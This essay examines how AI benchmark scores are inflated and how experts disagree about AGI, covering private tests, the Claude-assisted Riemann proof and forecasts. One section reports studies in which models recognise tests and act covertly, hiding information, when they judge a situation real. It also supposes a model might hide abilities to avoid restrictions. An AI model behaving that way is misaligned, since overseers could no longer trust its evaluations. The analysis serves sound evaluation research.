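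Publishing only the highest rating among several versions inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each version's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points above the true value on average. A company that submits only one version gets no such advantage. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the top version's lead may be real, but a reader who sees only its rating can't tell how much.

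The choice of settings can change a model's score even more. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on one widely used index between its lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. The cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. A company can truthfully advertise only the top score, but a customer who uses the cheapest setting gets a much weaker system.

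The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Science News in 2025 that many developers publish a single accuracy figure for each benchmark and don't say which types of question the model got wrong. Two models could both score 80% even if one made occasional mistakes across the whole subject and the other failed completely at a fifth of it.

### When a model recognises a test

While working on the Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had correctly inferred that the request was a test, and it wrote code to satisfy the hidden tests as well as the task description. Recognising the test probably raised its score in this case.

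*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing.

Recognising a test can change how a model acts. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information, when they reasoned that they were being tested, and more likely to do so when they reasoned that the situation was real. The experiment tested honesty, so it gives little evidence about whether ability scores are too high or too low. A model might work more carefully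 in a test, or it might hide an ability if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

Making tests more realistic should help, but the instructions for some tests reveal that the situation is simulated. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis tells the model that it is in a "simulated workplace scenario". Artificial Analysis can measure the quality of the resulting documents, but can't infer from them how the model would behave if it thought a real client was waiting.

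### Private tests

AA-Briefcase is part of the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of the index that relied on private material from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for AI companies to game. Later that month it replaced a customer-service test with a private test of business software, which brought the share to 45%. Version 5 of the index, released on 28 October, raised the share to 60%. The private material is the tasks in some of these tests and the solutions in CritPt, a set of physics problems.

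Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the new version with 58 points. The models that lost ground were open-weight, meaning that anybody can download their trained networks. IT之家 reports that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been three points behind the leader on the previous version and was now 12 behind, with 46. Its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best models already downloadable, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. GLM-5.3 had scored 45 in a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited in September.

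IT之家 says that the new version removed points that models had gained by optimising for public questions. Kimi's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, fits this explanation. But Kimi trailed the leaders most obviously on two other tests. It scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, and 34% to Astra's 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. HLE-Diamond isn't private, and Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't seem to be either, so secrecy can't explain those gaps. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's model beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 28% to 25.7%, on a coding test that appears to be private.

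In the same update, Artificial Analysis also made the tests harder, gave more weight to long practical tasks and dropped four older benchmarks. Open-weight models may simply be worse at the new kinds of work. Measuring how much public questions had inflated their scores would require testing the same models on public and private questions of equal difficulty.

Private tests are also harder to audit. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it had the tasks, the tests and the original repairs. The benchmark also draws on private code, but the audit covered only the public tasks, so its estimate of 30% can't be applied to the rest. With a private test, customers have to trust the owner to find the mistakes. Artificial Analysis has published some of its own corrections. For example, it raised the time limit for code on a science benchmark from 60 seconds to 300 because the old limit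 failed some correct programs that ran slowly. It also publishes a small sample of AA-Briefcase, so outsiders can see the style of the tasks but can't check the ones used for scoring.

Private tasks don't stay entirely private either, because an examiner has to send them to a commercial model to test it, usually through the developer's own servers. The developer doesn't receive an answer key, but it could save the tasks, have a strong model solve them and train on the solutions. There is no public evidence that companies do this with Artificial Analysis's tests, and a contract could forbid it, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. This risk is presumably why ARC Prize describes the games it uses to test commercial models as only "semi-private".

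Each run of a test increases the exposure of its tasks. Artificial Analysis attempts each of the 132 tasks in its new coding test three times, so testing a model at five effort settings sends the developer material from 1,980 attempts. Grading can expose items too. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, and each judging request includes the task's instructions and one of the marking criteria. Using several judges makes the test less likely to favour one company's models, but parts of the marking scheme then pass through AI systems built by companies whose models the test ranks.

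### Fresh tasks and independent examiners

Examiners can avoid some of this by using new tasks for each round, which a program can produce cheaply. 𝜏²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, uses 114 of 2,285 program-generated telephone-support tasks. A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training ended, so new tasks protect well against contamination. But they do little to prevent training towards a test, because generated tasks all belong to the same family and a developer can write a similar generator for training.

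New tasks written by people can be more varied, but they take expert time, so there are usually fewer. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 tasks. On a pass-or-fail test of that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way, too wide to rank models three points apart. New tasks also don't stay useful for long. Artificial Analysis added the 2025 AIME mathematics exam to its index in August 2025 and dropped it the following January, in an update that *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes as a move away from saturated tests.

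Independent runs are the best defence against selective reporting. If an outside examiner gives every model the same prompts and publishes every result, a company can't hide its bad ones. Independent runs don't fix flawed test items, though. An examiner who used SWE-bench Verified would have got the same inflated scores as everyone else. The examiner also has to decide which tests to include and how much weight to give each, and the drop in GLM-5.3's score shows how much those choices can matter.

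### Checks against real work

The most direct way to check a test is to see whether high scores on it predict good work elsewhere. David Rein, a researcher at METR, told Science News that benchmark results gave little information about real-world ability, though they were reasonable for comparing models. In the article's example from medicine, one study suggested that GPT-4 could outperform doctors at diagnosis, but more detailed research found that similar models did far worse than doctors when the test imitated real conditions. Those models are now old, so the example is better evidence about tests than about what current AI can do in a hospital.

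Some newer benchmarks try to include this check in their scoring. FrontierCode 2.0, the new coding test in the Intelligence Index, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Maintainers might reject a fix that passes every test if it rewrites half the program or ignores the project's style. DeepSeek's model scored 28%, the best result for any model with released weights. Scores are lower than on SWE-bench Pro, but this can't be attributed to the stricter standard alone because the tasks also differ.

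But Artificial Analysis marks each attempt with automated tests and another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, rather than asking the maintainers. Luna judges whether the work meets a written list of criteria. This makes the benchmark affordable to repeat, but somebody still has to check that Luna accepts the same changes a maintainer would. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety used on freelance projects passed more than twice as many as the human evaluators did.

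A company considering a model can run a better test for its own purposes. It can give the model fifty jobs that its staff finished last month, have the staff grade the results without knowing whether a person or the model did each one, and record how long the corrections take. The model's developer is unlikely to have trained it on those jobs, and the graders know what the work is for. The company would learn a great deal, but the result would be weak evidence about AGI because it covers one employer's work and other people usually can't inspect it.

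## Why experts read the same results differently

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk, who has invested heavily in AI, wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that AI still couldn't drive as well as a teenager. They disagreed about what the proof showed about AI in general, not about whether it was correct, and much of the disagreement about AGI is of this kind.

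### The proof and the driving argument

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. When a proof is too long for anyone to read, one danger is that the code proves something subtly different from the hypothesis. To check for this, volunteers took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

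The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but it has not yet won the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided how its rules apply to a proof that relied so heavily on AI. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

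How much of the work Claude did is less certain. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he hasn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Alpöge is an Anthropic employee describing an internal version of Claude. The proof is strong evidence of what that model can do with a mathematician, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

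LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026). Musk's side, he said, has billions of hours of training data and still has no "level 5" car, one that can drive itself in all conditions. LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

Other users correctly objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, but those years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and even one billion hours of driving data would be 10,000 times as many. A better objection is that driverless taxis already carry passengers, and that few teenagers with 20 hours of practice could drive safely in all conditions. LeCun's example is therefore good evidence that machines need far more data than people to learn to drive, but only weak evidence that they can't drive.

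It also doesn't show that the model behind the proof would be bad at driving, since nobody seems to have tried to teach it. Musk's claim has a bigger gap because, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he neither named a superintelligent model nor gave specific evidence for one.

### The view that AGI is already here

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a much more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and ask what people normally accept as evidence of it. Nobody is good at everything, and experts make mistakes in their own fields. We still credit strangers with general intelligence after talking to them, without looking inside their heads.

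Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the researchers' three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The researchers concluded that leading models had already reached the first two tiers and that demanding the third would deny general intelligence to nearly everyone.

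Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google reaches a similar conclusion from how the models learn. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas considers language "AGI-complete". He argues that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word in any text, and that once it can do that, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In humans, brain damage can destroy language while sparing the ability to do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas replies that these abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models.

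Critics of the *Nature* article mostly attacked its comparison with people. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that a human mind is more mysterious than a language model. He says we can explain a person's clever behaviour only by intelligence, but we know that engineers built the model to predict text, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without any intelligence. He says AGI is possible in principle, but showing that a system has it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism can't fully explain.

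That standard is probably impossible to meet, because engineers will always know roughly how they built a machine. It also implies that humans would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human answer in terms of cells and chemistry, a conclusion nobody would accept.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger version of the point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything else we know, including how the speaker came to exist. A person who answers a hard question has the same kind of brain as we do, so it is reasonable to assume that they reached the answer roughly as we would. We can't assume this about a machine trained on the writing of millions of people. We therefore need more evidence to conclude that the machine is intelligent than we do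 for a person. This isn't prejudice, but it also doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and colleagues inconsistently define general intelligence by what humans can do but call requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans perform, their own definition gives them a reason to count it.

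### The view that AGI is a few years away

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In an April interview on StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he said that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were unsolved, and that AGI would probably require all three. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience after its release. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) adds consistency to the list, because models that solve difficult mathematics problems still make basic logical mistakes.

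Hassabis nevertheless expects to build on today's methods. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes him as saying that there might be "one or 2 things missing". This is his main difference from LeCun, who thinks language models are the wrong foundation.

He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", but reports of it differ. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 has to derive general relativity, while *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (Exame, 2026) says it has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from knowledge up to 1901. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and some of the ideas behind general relativity, so a system with the later cut-off would have a considerable head start.

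Almost no human could pass either version of the test. It belongs to Chen and colleagues' top tier, so Hassabis and Chen could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to pass, because the problem was already famous and Hassabis wants a system that can also come up with an interesting hypothesis.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues mainly from the speed of progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that models took only four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He prefers to talk about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would be smarter than top humans in most fields, work alone for long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies of itself and run much faster than people. *Dario Amodei, The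 Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary on his essay, counts three of these abilities as significant obstacles: being smarter than top humans, working alone for long periods and coordinating many copies.

The AI Futures Project forecasts separate milestones, which Todd lists, instead of a single date for AGI. The automated coder comes before a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could automate AI research entirely, and a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters who expect rapid progress often assume that the early milestones would speed up the later ones. Todd put the chance of automated AI research before 2029 at about 25% and thought that fully general AI could follow soon afterwards.

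### The view that AGI is far off, or needs another method

LeCun has long argued that intelligence requires a model of how the physical world behaves, and that text alone is a poor way to acquire one. Children and animals learn that unsupported objects fall long before anyone could explain it to them. On this view, better scores in mathematics and programming are real progress, but not toward the understanding of the physical world that intelligence requires.

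Gary Marcus puts more emphasis on reliability. In their longer reply to Chen and colleagues, he, Quattrociocchi and others list what they think models still lack: persistent goals, long-horizon reasoning, and the ability to work without people setting up the task and correcting the results. They also discount models' solutions to several problems posed by Paul Erdős, because the models mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. They wrote this before the Riemann proof. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can judge how new its ideas are.

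Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early, makes a version of Chollet's objection. He complains about how much material AI systems need to learn, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and reasoned better.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The argument depends on that requirement, and someone can accept that mathematics cannot adequately model the brain but still doubt that a machine needs to copy it. Engineers built aeroplanes without modelling a bird's muscles, and Claude contributed to the proof without containing a model of a mathematician's brain.

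### The view that the term misleads

Some researchers think the argument over dates is a mistake. Melanie Mitchell has warned that a machine's score on the bar exam may not mean what the same score means for a person, and her warning applies to the idea of AGI as a whole. If a person who has one ability usually has certain others, but a machine may not, then "human-level" has no single meaning for a machine.

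The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AGI isn't a useful milestone, because no level of capability would change the economy suddenly, and companies would still need years to reorganise their work around AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same, and argues that the problem lies more in the question than in their answer.

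Todd would rather people named a specific ability, such as automating AI research, instead of AGI. He also doesn't want them to announce AGI early, because if AGI is supposed to transform the world and somebody says it is already here, the public may reasonably conclude that it was never a big deal. Agüera y Arcas could reply that the definition shouldn't depend on which announcement would be useful.

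### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, treats the proof as evidence of what AI can do in nearly every other field. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his argument that when OpenAI's o3 did well in a mathematics competition in late 2024, it was already solving problems intellectually harder than those in everyday engineering and business. Models became good at programming once developers had supplied the missing knowledge and tools. Wang considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the main problems of almost any other field, so he expects the same progress in those fields. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, he describes the remaining hurdles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

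Wang assumes that difficulty is a single scale, so that anything able to do the hardest task could do the easier ones with some help. This roughly works for people, since someone who can prove a great theorem can also arrange for a plumber to come. But Todd noted early in 2026 that models were worse than almost all adults at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A human scale of difficulty hardly reflects what makes such a job hard for a machine. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists have argued over general intelligence for a century, and that AI researchers have repeated much of that dispute without referring to it.

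Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest measuring how a system's strengths and weaknesses are spread instead of averaging them. Let ψ(h) be the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Their formulas for spread and generality are:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality = 1/S

A system that solves easy tasks reliably and then fails at a clear point has a small spread, while one that fails at odd places all along the scale has a larger one. Spread therefore reflects the unevenness that bothers people about jagged abilities. But suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. S² is 1/12 for the first and 64/12 for the second, which gives generality scores of 3.46 and 0.43. The first system scores eight times as high, although the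 second can do everything the first can and more. The formula therefore needs a separate measure of capability, and combining the two brings back the problem of how much a strength should count.

Wang's claim can be tested by giving the model that worked on the proof the manuals, the passwords and a few weeks of practice at running a small office. If he is right, it should become good at the job. If it still forgets to pay the rent, it lacked something other than know-how.

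### Whether test results carry over to work

The proof is unusually good evidence that a model's mathematical ability is useful outside tests, because the answer was not in the training data and the model was not trying to satisfy a grader. Amodei's figure for code also concerns real work, though writing most of the code is different from doing most of a programmer's job.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when told the evidence was uncertain. A benchmark that scored only the final ratings would have missed this difference, which an editor relying on the model would have discovered only later.

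They also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This evidence is weaker because the estimate is a forecast, and the studies behind this part of their argument date from 2023 to 2025, before the models that now worry or impress people. Slow adoption could also keep the economic effect small even if the models were very capable.

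Dhar and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena didn't always prefer the models with higher ARC-AGI scores. That result casts doubt on puzzles as a measure of general usefulness. However, visitors may prefer a friendly answer to a clever one, so the mismatch doesn't show which measure is worse. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more generally that rising scores can't show that a model meets the requirements of general intelligence if the tests don't measure all of them.

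People who trust the scores should be less confident in them if AI writes most of a company's code for two years and the company produces no more working software than before. Marcus should also doubt his own view if an accounting firm does a full year's work with a tenth of its staff and outside auditors find no more errors than usual.

### Whether a system must keep learning, or have a body

Chen and colleagues dismiss the objection that models need too much data. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is a good answer if the question is how well someone plays today, but it doesn't address Hassabis's concern. He wants a system that can keep learning, and even a chess master would soon start losing if they could never learn another opening.

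David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages the ability to form new memories. He doesn't think such a deficit stops a person from being generally intelligent. He seems right about the person, but somebody with severe Korsakoff's syndrome can be intelligent and still be unable to hold most jobs, so the deficit may matter a great deal under OpenAI's definition of AGI and very little under Chen's.

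Greg Brockman thinks that letting a model write notes solves much of the problem of continual learning. An employer could test this by giving a model the same job for six months without retraining it, then comparing its work in the first and last months. Hassabis would have less reason to call continual learning unsolved if the notes alone made the model improve as much as a new employee does, but if the model kept repeating mistakes it had written down, Brockman would have to reconsider.

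Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking to argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. He communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence clearly didn't depend on moving about. But Hawking fell ill at about 21, after two decades of walking, handling things and seeing what happened, so his case can't show that a mind could learn about the world without a body. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, adds that supporters of embodiment usually care about feedback from an environment and don't insist on human limbs.

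LeCun's position would look much weaker if a model trained mostly on text could learn to control an unfamiliar robot in 20 hours. It would look stronger if systems trained on video learned physical tasks quickly while language models of similar size needed thousands of times as much practice.

### Whether the trends will continue

People who think AGI is near can point to several years of fast progress and to forecasts that have moved closer. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner by May 2026, and in two to three years by October. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. When a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction, the first revision was probably too small. But these are one man's estimates, and he has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and the public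 take AI more seriously.

Amodei's predictions are older and easier to check. In January 2025, according to Free Press Journal, he projected that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which sets a deadline between January 2027 and January 2028.

The best argument for a slowdown outside certain fields is that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, since Lean can reject any invalid step, however long the proof. No program can reject a bad management decision or an unkind letter to a customer in the same way. In November, none of the models METR tested managed to design evaluations that its staff found useful. If the next generation of models can, the trend will have spread to work that is hard to check. If they can't, and proofs keep getting longer, LeCun and Marcus will have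 good evidence that the trend is narrower than it looks.

### What expert surveys asked

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Aguilera Briones reports that respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, of "high-level machine intelligence", defined for them as machines that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than people. But they expected a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, only by 2116.

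Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Under the literal wording of the questions, the second event therefore can't come after the first. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference between the answers, because both questions were about what machines could do. The respondents may have thought of separate activities when they read "task", and of everything a nurse or manager does when they read "occupation".

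| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | September 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to January 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General AI", which must also assemble a model car | November 2030 |
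| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date by 69 years within one survey, more than three times the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the researchers' forecast of 2047. Different definitions also explain some of that smaller gap, because the researchers' question covered physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people, while Hassabis was talking about cognition.

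The survey's age probably explains part of the gap too. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. The 2023 respondents had seen GPT-4 but not the reasoning models that came later. These figures can't precisely separate the effects of definition, date and real disagreement about technology, but they show that a list of "AGI dates" is close to useless without the questions respondents were asked.

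### Who gains from each answer

The Riemann announcement came in the same week that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. According to Mint, Alpöge asked Amodei beforehand whether he could announce the result, because of the upcoming debut. Wang works for Meta, whose models trail its rivals', so the view that only routine engineering problems remain is convenient for the company. Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist, also runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in 2026 to design drugs with AI.

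Sceptics and university researchers have interests as well. LeCun left Meta to found a company pursuing a different approach to AI, which would have better prospects if language models reached a limit. Marcus has written six books about AI and cognitive science and has an interest in winning a public bet he made. A university researcher who declares in *Nature* that AGI has arrived will get more attention than one who says the question is complicated.

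Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from it, like a safety rule written by the company it regulates, though that doesn't make the definition false. How much this matters depends on whether anyone else can check the claim. Anthropic gained from the proof, but anyone with enough computing power can check it by compiling the code, and dozens of people have. Nobody else can check Alpöge's account of how much of the work Claude did, or Hassabis's feeling that AGI is "soon".
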